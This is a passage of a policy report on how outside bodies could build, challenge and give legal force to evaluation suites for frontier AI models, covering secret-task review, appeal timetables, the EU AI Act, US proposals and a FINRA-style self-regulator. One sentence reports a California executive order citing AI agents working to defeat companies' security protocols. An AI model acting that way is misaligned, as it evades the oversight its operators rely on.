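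Their conclusion seems broadly right, but the model omits the main benefit of publishing tasks: outsiders find mistakes, as they did in Humanity's Last Exam. If outsiders' corrections count as new work, item-level transparency raises A as well as δ, and the best policy depends on which effect is larger. Procedural transparency can't fully replace item-level transparency, since a committee can publish its methods in full and still have the wrong password in its answer key.

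Current suites differ in what they keep secret and from whom. MLCommons keeps half of AILuminate's prompts secret, and the US government's classified cyber tests are closed to the public. OpenAI had access to most of the FrontierMath solutions that outsiders couldn't see.

If an evaluator tests a model on the developer's servers, the text of every task, including secret ones, passes through them. The developer might then support a challenge with details that no outside scientist has seen. Testing contracts should forbid developers from keeping this text or training on it, and a challenger who relies on it should have to explain how they got it.

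### Five ways to check a secret task

There are at least five ways to let people test a claim about a task without publishing it.

| Method | What a challenger can prove | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared reviewers read and run the task | The answer is wrong or the scoring is faulty | Whether outsiders should believe the reviewers |
| The owner publishes retired or sample tasks | Tasks from the same process are often faulty | Whether a particular live task is faulty |
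| The owner publishes statistics on each task | The results follow an odd pattern | What causes the pattern |
| A second team rebuilds the task from its specification | The result depends on details outside the specification | Which version is the better test |
| An ombudsman with full access investigates | The owner broke its rules or ignored evidence | Technical points that need another expert |

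Cleared reviewers offer the most direct proof, because they can try the payroll task and find the unprotected password. To keep the process fair, the challenger could choose one reviewer from an approved list and the suite's owner another, and the two could agree on a third. The reviewers would publish the ruling and the type of fault, but not the details. Each extra reader makes a leak more likely. If each has a 1% chance of leaking something in a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 5% with five readers and 18% with 20.

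Publishing old tasks is cheaper and lets anyone take part. If outsiders find faults in six of 40 published tasks, the estimated fault rate is 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7% to 29%. That estimate holds only if the 40 are a random sample. Retired tasks will look worse than live ones, since faults are a reason to retire them, and samples chosen by the owner will probably look better. A high rate would justify an audit of the whole suite but couldn't settle a dispute over one task.

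Statistics can help reviewers decide where to look. Suppose 20 models try a task, and only two of the ten strongest pass it while seven of the ten weakest do. The answer key might be wrong. But if ability made no difference to the result, chance alone would produce a pattern at least this lopsided about 3.5% of the time, so the pattern justifies inspecting the task but not retiring it. Statistics can't help with a task that every model fails. Terminal-Bench's records also showed that pass rates alone don't separate faulty tasks from hard ones. Owners should publish these figures without naming the models, or developers could work out which tasks to attack.

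A rebuilt task is especially useful for challenging a result. If a model passes the original payroll task in eight of ten runs and the rebuilt one in four of ten, the gap is only two standard errors. At the same pass rates over 30 runs of each version, it would be about 3.5. The rebuilt task might be harder, so the evaluator should run several other models on both versions. If they all do worse on the rebuilt task, it is harder. If only the first model does, its developer may have trained on the original. However, rebuilding takes weeks, and a second team may build something quite different if the specification is vague, which would be a reason to rewrite the specification.

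An ombudsman is an official who investigates complaints independently of the people who made the decision. With access to every task and record, the ombudsman could find, for example, that three reviewers had reported the same fault and that nobody had passed their reports to the committee. A member of the public could never prove this alone. The ombudsman needs a fixed term and a budget for experts, and shouldn't depend on the suite's owner for reappointment.

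The best way to challenge a secret task depends on why it is secret. A task kept secret only to prevent models from training on it can be made public once it is no longer used. A hazardous task may have to stay secret permanently, and rebuilding it would create a second set of dangerous material. For hazardous tasks, the best combination is a small group of cleared reviewers, an ombudsman, and published statistics too broad to reveal what the tasks contain. For ordinary held-out tasks, the owner should also publish a random sample each year and replace the tasks it publishes.

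### Too many challenges or too few

Developers can afford to file far more challenges than anyone else, and fees won't restrain them. ANSI charges $1,200 to appeal against its approval of a standard. At that price, a developer would pay $24,000 for 20 challenges, which is trivial if the challenges postpone a legal duty, while a single challenge would be a real expense for a small charity. It would work better to limit the number of urgent challenges and charge no fee to individuals or public-interest groups.

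Frequent challenges can do harm even if the reviewers rule on each one correctly, because developers whose models score near a threshold have a reason to report only the faults that raise those scores. Suppose 20 of 200 tasks have faulty scoring, and ten of them wrongly pass a model while the other ten wrongly fail it. The model also passes 110 of the 180 sound tasks, or 61.1%, so a 60% threshold should cover it. The threshold does cover it, because its official score is 120 out of 200, exactly 60%.

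The developer then challenges the ten undeserved passes and rightly wins every case, but nobody reports the other ten faults. The score falls to 110 out of 190, or 57.9%, which puts the model below the threshold. Jakarta EE's rules are similarly one-sided, because a successful challenge can only remove a test. Anyone who thinks a test is missing must request an improvement, which has to wait for a larger release.

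Letting outsiders challenge tasks helps only if they have enough information to find the faults that developers don't report. The ombudsman should therefore check every task that a model fails. A random check of ten of this model's 80 failures would find only about one of the ten faulty tasks. AI agents could check the failures first, as they did in OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, and cleared reviewers could then examine whatever the agents flagged.

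Outsiders also need a broader right to complain than ANSI or Jakarta EE gives them. A hospital patient whose records someone might steal with a model's help would struggle to show a direct and material interest in one payroll task. It would be simpler to let anyone challenge a task and screen complaints by their evidence. An outsider who can't see a secret task shouldn't need logs or a worked solution to start a challenge. A specific reason to doubt the published rationale or statistics should be enough for a cleared reviewer to examine the task.

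### A 30-day review before release

Suppose a developer has to give a model to an evaluator 30 days before release. ANSI's timetable wouldn't fit, since it allows 15 working days just to file an appeal, followed by a hearing in person. Nor would NAEP's 45 days for access to the questions. Jakarta EE's two weeks would fit, if reviewers kept to them. A possible schedule for an AI suite is:

| Days | Step |
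|---|---|
| 1–10 | The evaluator runs the suite and gives the developer a provisional score |
| 11–13 | The developer files its challenges with evidence, and the ombudsman files any faults found among the failures |
| 14 | Staff work out which challenges could change the model's legal position |
| 15–22 | Three cleared reviewers rerun those tasks and rule on them |
| 23–24 | The developer or the ombudsman may appeal |
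| 25–28 | A separate panel rules on the appeal |
| 29–30 | The evaluator issues the score |

The short appeal would cover procedure, as ANSI's appeals do, along with obvious factual errors, such as a wrong answer key. A full technical appeal, perhaps with a rebuilt task, could follow within 90 days of release and would review the substance again, as IETF appeals can.

A model might pass 122 of 200 tasks, or 61%. Its developer argues that faults in the practice networks made five of the passed tasks too easy, and asks the reviewers to remove them. Removing all five would lower the score to 117 of 195, or 60%. The threshold applies to the model either way, so these cases can wait until after release.

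With six such challenges, the score could fall to 116 out of 194, or 59.8%, and the reviewers have to rule on them. If each task needs 20 hours of specialist work, six need 120 hours, or 40 for each of the three reviewers, which is just possible in eight days. Sixty challenges would need 1,200 hours and 30 reviewers.

The suite's owner could therefore limit each developer to ten urgent challenges per review and let the developer choose its strongest. Reviewing them would take each of three reviewers about 67 hours, so the owner would need two more reviewers on call. On a 200-task suite, removing ten tasks that a model passed can lower its score below 60% only if it started below 62%. The developer of a higher-scoring model might still have a good case if many of the suite's tasks were faulty. If most of the ten challenges succeeded, the reviewers should take another 30 days to examine the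 developer's remaining challenges, and the rules would apply to the model in the meantime.

Reviewers will sometimes miss the deadline. Removing the task by default, as Jakarta EE does, would reward a developer for overloading them. It is safer to keep counting the task. The model's provisional coverage would then end after 30 more days if the disputed task put the model above the threshold and the developer didn't cause the delay. This tells the developer how long a mistake can last and gives the suite's owner a strong reason to hire enough reviewers.

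Outsiders can't take part in this review directly, because they normally won't know that an unreleased model is being tested. They have to be able to file challenges all year, and those challenges have to concern the suite instead of a particular model. The owner could have 15 days to arrange an inspection or appoint a cleared reviewer, and another 45 to give a reasoned answer. If the owner missed either deadline, the case would go to the ombudsman, who could put the task before the reviewers without waiting for the owner.

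## How an outside body's suite gains legal force and public acceptance

A consortium can publish a suite with a 60% threshold, but nothing happens to a model that crosses it until a public authority gives the score legal effect. The authority can do this in several ways, some of which leave it with much more control than others when the tasks change.

### Five legal routes

| Route | What the public authority keeps | What happens when the tasks change |
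|---|---|---|
| The law cites one fixed version of the suite | Full control, since only the authority can change the citation | Nothing, until the authority amends the law |
| The law cites whichever version is current | The power to drop the reference | The legal test changes at once |
| Presumption of conformity: meeting a recognised standard counts as meeting a broader legal duty | The duty itself, and the choice of standards to recognise | Nothing, until the authority recognises the new version |
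| A supervisor approves each of the outside body's rules | A veto, and sometimes the power to rewrite rules | Nothing, until the supervisor approves |
| Officials use the score only as evidence | The whole decision | Officials decide how much the new score matters |

Citing a fixed version of a suite is safest for the authority, which can examine the tasks before adopting them. US federal agencies must do so when they make an outside document part of a regulation, because federal publication rules limit each reference to one approved edition. Agencies are often slow to update these references, and some federal workplace rules still cite crane standards from the 1960s. An AI suite could be saturated within a year, and any leaked tasks would still count until the reference was updated.

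Citing the current version avoids that problem but lets the body that chooses the tasks change who is covered without asking anyone. For example, a law covering models that score above 60% on the current version of Terminal-Bench would have stopped applying to Anthropic's Fable 5 when the harder tasks came out. In the United States, such a law would also invite a constitutional challenge, since courts have long objected to private bodies making binding rules without government review.

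Under a presumption of conformity, the law sets a broad duty, such as testing a model properly before release, and a developer that follows a recognised standard doesn't have to prove separately that it complied. Developers may instead comply in their own way if they can justify it. This optional approach works for deciding how a developer should test a model, but much less well for deciding which models the rules cover, because no developer would volunteer for a suite that could only bring it extra duties.

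Using a score only as evidence limits the damage from any one bad task. If a model reaches 61% because of a faulty scoring rule, an official can take the fault into account. But developers can't tell in advance whether the rules will cover them, and an official who wants a particular outcome can reach it more easily.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and it treats benchmark results mainly as evidence. Under Article 51, a model is in this category if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Read literally, this relative definition could stop covering a model once newer ones overtake it, even though the model could do as much harm as before.

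Benchmarks can establish these capabilities, but the Act also has a simpler test. It presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model that used less computing power, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Benchmarks and evaluations are one of the seven criteria that Annex XIII lists for this decision, and others include the model's size and number of users.

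The Act does not specify any benchmarks or scores, so the Commission would choose the tests, with advice from the scientific panel. The Commission can amend the thresholds and add benchmarks through delegated acts, rules it makes under a power granted by the legislature. The European Parliament and the member governments have three months to object and can extend this by another three. If the tests were updated quarterly, each set would come into force just as the next was due.

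Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office test a model itself if a developer's documents aren't enough to determine whether the developer has complied, or if the office needs to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the tests and can request access to the model, including its source code. Developers that refuse can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

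In *AI benchmarking* (2025), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre warns that tests with commercial roots may discourage self-criticism, which is a good reason for the Commission to keep treating benchmarks only as evidence. The centre also wants policymakers to help assess which benchmarks people can trust, which would be a new job for most of them.

Developers can follow a Code of Practice that independent experts drafted with comments from about 1,000 participants. The Commission published it in July 2025. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to run state-of-the-art evaluations for four kinds of risk: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Each developer chooses its own tests, and the AI Office can question the choice. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed, while Meta refused. Following the code helps a developer demonstrate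 compliance but doesn't create the presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard would.

European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and a standard creates the presumption of conformity once the Commission publishes a reference to it. In 2023 the Commission asked for standards by April 2025 on high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The committee that writes them, JTC 21, missed the deadline. In October 2025 its parent organisations allowed the most delayed drafts to skip the final vote if they had passed an earlier ballot. The Commission then proposed postponing most of the high-risk duties, which were due to start in August 2026. In May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member governments agreed to move the start to December 2027.

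The postponement doesn't affect the core duties for general-purpose models, which began in August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026, although models already on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. As of December 2026, Europe has a working legal process for classifying advanced models but no shared evaluation suite.

### When a private standard becomes law

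Three rulings by the EU's Court of Justice suggest what would happen if a suite gained legal status. The first arose after James Elliott Construction built a youth centre in Dublin with crushed stone from Irish Asphalt. The stone contained pyrite, which swelled and cracked the building. The dispute depended partly on a harmonised standard for such stone. In 2016 the court ruled that the standard was part of EU law, although a private organisation had written it, because the Commission had requested it, supervised the work and given it legal effect. Judges could therefore interpret it. If an AI suite had the same status, judges could have to decide whether a model that guesses a password has broken into a server.

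The second case is harder to reconcile with held-out tasks. Public.Resource.Org, a nonprofit that publishes legal materials, and another group asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, three of them on toys. The Commission refused, to protect the commercial interests of the standards bodies that sell them. In 2024 the court overturned the refusal, reasoning that people have an overriding interest in being able to read standards that are part of the law.

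A suite's owner could try to satisfy this ruling by publishing the definition of the ability, the scoring method and the threshold, while keeping the tasks secret, like the questions in a driving theory test. No court has decided whether that is enough. EU access rules let the Commission withhold documents to protect public security, no matter how strong the public interest in reading them is, so hazardous tasks would be easier to keep secret than ordinary ones.

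The third case was about how to measure compliance with a legal limit. EU law limits the tar and nicotine that a cigarette may emit and requires laboratories to measure them by ISO methods. A Dutch foundation against youth smoking argued that these methods understate what people inhale, because smokers' lips and fingers cover tiny holes in the filter that stay open in a testing machine. It also objected to the tobacco industry's part in writing the methods. In 2022 the court upheld the legislature's choice of the ISO methods. It added that, because the EU had never officially published them, they could bind tobacco companies, which had access to them, but not the general public.

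The legislature in that case set a limit and left an outside body to choose the measurement. If the foundation is right about the holes, a cigarette that meets the limit in the laboratory can exceed it when someone smokes it. A threshold for AI models would have the same weakness if the people who set it ignored the evaluation tasks.

### Who would choose the tests in the United States

Under Circular A-119, which the White House budget office last revised in 2016, US federal agencies should use voluntary consensus standards instead of writing their own, unless this would be illegal or impractical. The organisation that writes the standards must be open and balanced, follow due process, have an appeals process and decide by consensus. These conditions are close to ANSI's. The policy also covers test methods, so an agency looking for an AI suite should first consider one from such an organisation.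 A consortium made up only of developers would probably fail the balance condition, but an agency may still use its suite. The agency always decides for itself whether an outside standard meets its needs.

The executive order of June 2026 instead keeps the choice of cyber tests inside the government. The order, published in the Federal Register, calls for a voluntary framework in which developers can find out whether a model under development counts as a covered frontier model. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", who get early access to strengthen their defences. The order also creates no right enforceable against the government, so a developer that thought a classified task was faulty couldn't rely on the order in court. The Federation of American Scientists says that the government has set no public criteria for choosing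 the trusted partners.

Officials can also act without a developer's consent. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that in June the government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. OpenAI significantly changed its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies called the government's actions excessive. A developer can therefore face serious consequences from a safety finding even where no law sets a threshold, and with less warning than a threshold would have given.

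A more detailed bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (July 2026), would cover developers according to computing power, revenue and spending, so no benchmark score could bring a company under its rules. It counts a model as "frontier" above 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years would have to hire a licensed organisation to verify their safety measures.

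Each verifier would propose its own benchmarks and a way to keep them up to date. A new Under Secretary of Commerce could license a verifier only after finding every part of its plan adequate, and would have to revoke the licence if new technology made its methods obsolete. The government would therefore approve a verifier's methods as a whole, and private organisations would choose the tasks.

This arrangement could easily produce several suites instead of one. A developer could choose the verifier with the most convenient tests, much as companies could once shop around for a favourable credit rating. To discourage this, the bill would take away a verifier's licence if models it has verified turn out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless the verifier had reported the problem and recommended adequate fixes that the developer failed to make. But that penalty comes after the failure. It would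 be better to require every verifier to run a common core of tasks, which the Under Secretary could perhaps do through the bill's minimum requirements for assessments.

The bill would also prevent states from adding their own auditing and verification duties for catastrophic risks (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). It went to two House committees on 23 July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no later action.

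California has moved faster. Its Senate Bill 53, in effect since January 2026, relies on developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, which officials can then check, according to GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026). Developers therefore still choose the tests. In September Governor Gavin Newsom signed two more laws, one creating a framework for independent organisations to assess AI models and the other creating a state register of AI auditors (Fox-Sowell, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). Before the framework law passed, a California Assembly analysis described a state commission that would develop and publish standards.

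Later that month, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cited cases of AI agents working to defeat companies' security protocols. A group of experts then advised the state on stronger rules. The resulting recommendations, published in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), propose that the state, not the companies, set baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testing during training, development and deployment. According to Johnson's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026), Newsom has presented the recommendations, which are not law, as a blueprint for legislation, but he leaves office in January 2027. A later law could have the state choose a common suite, or it could set general goals and let each tester pick the tasks. The second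 option would give the state much less control than "baseline standards" suggests.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Who chooses the tests |
|---|---|---|
| EU designation of models with systemic risk | In force | The Commission, with scientific advice |
| EU Code of Practice | In use, voluntary | Each developer, with checks by the AI Office |
| US executive order on cyber capabilities | In force, voluntary for developers | Federal agencies, in secret |
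| FRONTIER Act | Bill in the House | Each verifier, with federal approval of its plan |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | In force | Each developer |
| California's November recommendations | Proposal | The state sets standards, but a law would have to settle who picks tasks |

### How FINRA works

Several proposals for an AI body use the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms, as their model. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, meaning that it makes and enforces rules for its own members, under the supervision of a public agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Fees from the firms fund most of its work.

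FINRA's bylaws require its board to have more public governors than industry ones. Public governors cannot have a material business relationship with a broker. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors: three from small firms, one from a mid-sized firm and three from large ones. This keeps the largest companies from taking all the industry seats, which a plain cap on developers would not prevent. The public majority isn't a complete safeguard. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* describes a worry about "composition drift", in which public members acquire conflicts of interest that gradually pull the board away from public priorities.

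The SEC publishes each significant rule that FINRA proposes and invites comments. It then normally has 45 days to approve the rule, reject it or open a longer review, which can bring the total to 240 days. Some minor rules take effect on filing, but the SEC can suspend them. The SEC can also amend FINRA's rules on its own initiative, and it hears appeals from firms that FINRA has punished.

Suppose an AI suite needed this approval for every release. The voting procedure outlined earlier takes 88 days, and the fastest approval would add 45, for a total of 133. The deciding body could still publish a release every quarter by preparing one while the supervisor examined the previous one, but the tasks would be about six weeks older when evaluators got them. After a 240-day review they would be eight months older, too late for many of them to be useful.

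A supervisor can oversee an exam without approving every item, as the SEC does with FINRA's exams for new brokers. FINRA files a content outline for each exam with the SEC and publishes the outline. It keeps the questions confidential, but the SEC can inspect them. A supervisor of AI could likewise approve the mix of topics, the weights and the rules for admitting tasks, and let the deciding body replace individual tasks within those limits. The right to inspect tasks would be of little use unless the supervisor had enough technical staff to exercise it.

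Congress defined who counts as a broker and required most brokers to join FINRA, so FINRA makes rules for firms already under its authority. A suite with a legal threshold, unlike FINRA, would help decide who is regulated. Its supervisor would therefore have more reason to examine anything that could move a model across that threshold.

Alpine Securities, a small brokerage in Utah, has challenged FINRA's powers as unconstitutional. In 2022 a FINRA panel ordered the firm's expulsion over fees it had charged customers. While Alpine's appeal was pending, FINRA accused it of breaking an interim order and sought to expel it through a faster procedure. That expulsion would have taken effect before the SEC reviewed the case, and a brokerage that can't trade may not survive long enough to win an appeal. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, the firm argued that a private organisation was using government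 power without government control.

In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington blocked FINRA from expelling Alpine before the SEC could review the decision. The court found that Alpine would probably succeed on that point, but didn't decide whether the rest of FINRA's structure was constitutional. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in June 2025. That month it also accepted a telephone subsidy system in which a private company calculates figures and a federal commission makes the decisions.

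These rulings allow an outside body to write and run tests, but they make it risky to let the body's score block a release automatically, because a developer could lose months of sales before any official reviewed a disputed task. The legal risk would be much smaller if a public agency had to confirm each classification before it took effect. The agency would need to work quickly, though, because a developer could otherwise release the model before the agency had decided.

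### Why people accept a result

Legal force doesn't ensure that people accept a suite. Legitimacy here means their willingness to accept a decision even when it goes against them. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf traced legitimacy to who takes part in a decision and whether the results are good. Vivien Schmidt added the fairness of the procedure that leads from participation to results.

Good results can sometimes make up for narrow participation. Most people don't know who writes the standards for electrical plugs and don't mind as long as the plugs are safe. The owner of a suite for dangerous capabilities will find it harder to earn trust through results, because if the rules cover a model and no disaster follows, nobody can tell whether the suite prevented one. The suite's mistakes are easier to see than its successes, particularly when a company complains about a delayed release.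 The owner's claim to trust therefore has to rest more on who took part and how fairly it treated them.

Some groups already object to a large role for companies. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other organisations asked Senate leaders to let the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards. They argued that companies had repeatedly broken the public's trust. A few public seats on a committee probably wouldn't satisfy these groups, because they object partly to what companies have done with their products.

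The Council on Foreign Relations doubts that people would trust a body whose tests reflect the fears of industry and the security services but ignore public worries about jobs, privacy and inequality. The body could cover those subjects in a separate suite. Adding them to a suite for dangerous capabilities would be a mistake, because a high score could then mean that a model is good at either bookkeeping or hacking. The body should also explain why it chose its subjects, so that people who disagree can respond to its reasons.

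### The accounting change of October 2008

The International Accounting Standards Board, a private organisation in London, writes accounting rules that listed companies in the EU must use for their group accounts. Each rule gains legal force there only when the EU adopts it, which is a form of public approval. Even a respected body can lose acceptance quickly if it drops its procedure under pressure.

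As markets fell in 2008, banks had to report large losses on assets held at market value. US rules allowed banks to move some assets out of that category in rare circumstances, while the board's rules did not. European leaders wanted the same freedom for their banks, and the Commission was ready to change the rule within the EU if the board didn't. On 13 October the board amended the rule without publishing a draft or inviting comments, after its trustees agreed to suspend the normal procedure. Banks could backdate the change to 1 July, before some of the worst losses. The EU adopted it two days later.

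Deutsche Bank reported a pre-tax profit of €93 million for the third quarter. Without the change, it would have reported a further €845 million of losses. The assets were the same either way, much as a model's capabilities stay the same when a committee changes its evaluation tasks.

The board had a reasonable argument for the change itself, because European and American banks were competing under different rules. It may also have kept its standards from being split up. But investors, who use the accounts, had no chance to object, and other governments could see that one large customer had forced a change in a few days. The organisation later tightened its procedure so that the board can shorten a comment period to less than 30 days only if three-quarters of the trustees agree, and can't skip it altogether.

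That is a sensible rule for an AI suite too. A leaked password might justify removing a task overnight, but a request to drop ten tasks a week before a major model's release should wait for comments, even if it comes from the government that gives the suite its legal force. Public approval protects a suite from its industry, but a government that can refuse to recognise the next version can use that threat to get the tasks it wants.

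### What other countries would need

Governments that import AI models have an interest in using an existing suite, since few can afford to build their own. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, members should base their product regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. The agreement applies to goods, so whether it covers an AI model that people use over the internet is unsettled. Its principles are still a useful guide to what other countries might demand.

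In 2000, a WTO committee agreed on six principles for developing international standards: transparency, openness, impartiality and consensus, effectiveness and relevance, coherence, and a development dimension. Transparency includes early notice of proposed standards and time to comment. Coherence means avoiding duplication with other international bodies. The development dimension asks standards bodies to help developing countries take part in practice. For an evaluation suite, that could mean paying for experts' time and travel, and providing the computing power to run the tasks.

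A suite from a small group of governments might not qualify as an international standard under WTO rules, even if its tasks were excellent. In a 2012 dispute over dolphin-safe tuna labels, Mexico relied on a definition from an agreement among several countries. The WTO's Appellate Body found that the definition wasn't an international standard under those rules, because countries could join the agreement only by invitation.

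Besides participating, a country that planned to rely on the scores would need its own experts to inspect a sample of held-out tasks and rerun some results. It would also need advance notice of new versions, and scores for each topic as well as the total. A country with many old factories could then give attacks on industrial equipment more weight than the suite's owner did, and set its own threshold without asking other countries to change theirs.

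Other governments may also doubt that an American suite would stay separate from American policy. The Council on Foreign Relations expects allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to accept a US industry-funded body as the judge of international standards. Claims Journal reported that the export controls of June 2026 blocked foreign nationals from using Anthropic's best models, which gives these allies another reason for reluctance. A country that depended on the suite would want a written promise of access to results during a dispute and a copy of the testing software on its own computers.

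Computer security has a modest precedent in the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, under which about 30 countries accept one another's security certificates for products such as firewalls. Countries that issue certificates check each other's work. The arrangement generally covers only the less demanding levels of testing, and a country can refuse a certificate on grounds of national security. Governments would probably treat an AI suite similarly, accepting a foreign score for an ordinary chatbot but repeating the tests themselves if a model seemed able to help someone attack a power grid.

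## Five designs compared on one disputed task

A government that relies on an outside evaluation suite needs to know how the suite's owner would handle a hard case. Disputes just before a model release are among the hardest, because the owner has little time and the developer may have a lot of money at stake.

### A disputed pump

Suppose a suite has 199 tasks, and the law puts extra duties on any model that passes at least 60% of the current version. A developer's unreleased model passes 119 tasks, or 59.8%. The suite's owner then adds a cybersecurity task, which the model also passes. Its score is now 120 out of 200, or 60%, so the developer must complete a safety assessment before it can release the model, which it plans to do in 30 days.

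The new task gives the model access to a fictional water company's network and tests whether it can take control of industrial equipment. The scoring program records a pass if a pump stops. The developer argues that its model never controlled any equipment and that the pump stopped because the model accidentally crashed the control server. If the owner changed the pass to a fail, the model's score would be 119 out of 200, or 59.5%.

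The owner keeps the practice network secret but has published the task's purpose and scoring rule. An engineer at a water company, who has never heard of the developer's model, reads them and writes to the owner. She thinks a crash should count as a pass because households lose their water either way.

Logs should show whether the server crashed, but whether a crash ought to count depends on the harm that the suite's owner wants to detect. None of the proposals for an AI testing body has a procedure detailed enough to settle both questions, so working through the dispute requires some assumptions, including that under every design the task counts until somebody with authority rules that it doesn't.

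### A body run by developers

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. They tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. By early December they did not appear to have launched it or named a board, although their working group had considered several well-known people for chief executive.

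The companies originally wanted federal oversight. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The authority would reportedly set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. It isn't clear what it could do to a company that ignored its standards.

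The case for such a body is mostly practical. The body needs no new law, which helps because Congress has passed little on AI. Its members already have the computing power, the models and many of the people who know how to test them. If the tests turn out to be good, a legislature can adopt them later.

The companies haven't said who would rule on a disputed task. We assume here that the authority has technical staff, some on loan from its members, and a board with one person from each founding company and two outsiders. We also assume that lawmakers have given its suite legal force. The staff could probably find out within a few days whether the server crashed, and the board could decide within a week whether a crash counts.

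If the developer is one of the founders, its board member should step aside, which leaves two competitors and two outsiders. A competitor whose model is already above the threshold would gain if the developer's model had to meet the same duties. A competitor whose model is just below the threshold might prefer a lenient ruling, in case its own model crashes the server too. If the two competitors agreed, they could stop the outsiders from getting a majority.

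The developer can send its logs straight to people it knows and will get a quick hearing. The water engineer can write a letter, but nobody has to answer it. The regulator relies on a ruling by the developer's rivals about a task the regulator may have no right to inspect.

A company outside the founding group would be in a worse position than a founder. The Straits Times reported that Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who would write them. The founders could answer part of this objection by opening the board to smaller developers, and the auditors they plan to certify could rerun disputed tasks. But if the authority can withdraw an auditor's certificate, the auditor has a reason not to embarrass the authority's members.

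Others object to self-regulation no matter how many companies take part. Bill Gates has called it insufficient for AI, according to Stan. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that a commercial race can make AI more dangerous. But Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

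Amodei agrees with the critics to a surprising extent. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports his warning that big technology companies shouldn't be trusted to regulate themselves. Anthropic is helping to set up a voluntary body while its chief executive asks for binding law. These positions are compatible if the body is temporary, but even a temporary body could give legislators an excuse to wait.

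### A self-regulator under a public supervisor

Hassabis's original proposal included the federal oversight that the companies' current plan lacks. The proposed body's board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. The body would work with federal agencies and the US national laboratories on national security tests. Developers would submit their models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. The body would consult developers on the first tests, but would eventually write its own and withhold them so that no developer could tune a model to them.

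Hassabis expects industry money to attract first-rate staff and pay for large-scale testing. He would exempt models below the frontier, such as those from start-ups and universities. He argues that a technically focused body could keep up with the field and become stricter if the risks grew.

In Hassabis's plan, a legal threshold would come in the later, compulsory stage, when the developer may not be able to see the task. He doesn't describe an appeals process. We assume that staff would rule first, a panel of the board would hear appeals, and the public supervisor would have the last word, much as the SEC does on FINRA's punishments. We also assume that the developer would get the logs of its own model's run. If the staff and the panel took ten days each, the developer would have the panel's ruling by day 20. The supervisor probably wouldn't finish by day 30, so in practice the panel would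 decide whether the model came out on time.

The logs would be enough to prove the crash, but without access to the practice network, the developer couldn't show that the server crashed more easily than a real one would. The water engineer could comment if the supervisor invited views on the scoring rules, but that would probably happen months before or after this dispute.

Hassabis's body would set the thresholds as well as the tasks. It could clear the developer by raising the threshold to 61% in its next quarterly update, without ruling on the crash. To prevent this, the supervisor would have to oversee both decisions. The regulator would rely on an industry-funded score and its own power to check that score, but it could do little checking without technical staff.

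It isn't clear which part of the US government could do the checking. In October 2026 President Trump named four officials to lead a Super Intelligence Force, but the force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Congress would have to give the force or another agency the power to overrule the body.

Critics also worry about industry funding. Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations in July 2026, compare it to the credit-rating business, where companies that issue bonds pay for their own ratings. That arrangement damaged public trust during the 2008 financial crisis. A compulsory levy would weaken the comparison, since no developer could withdraw its money.

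Their warning about espionage is harder to answer. A body with early access to every leading lab's models would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies, and some of its findings would be national secrets. FINRA has never handled anything similar. The body could test the most sensitive models at the national laboratories, which are used to protecting secrets, but the government would then control much of the testing.

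Hassabis also expects "Frontier Lab" status to carry prestige. If customers came to value the label, a small company might want the pump task to count, and the body would face pressure both to include the task and to exclude it.

### A public agency that writes the tests

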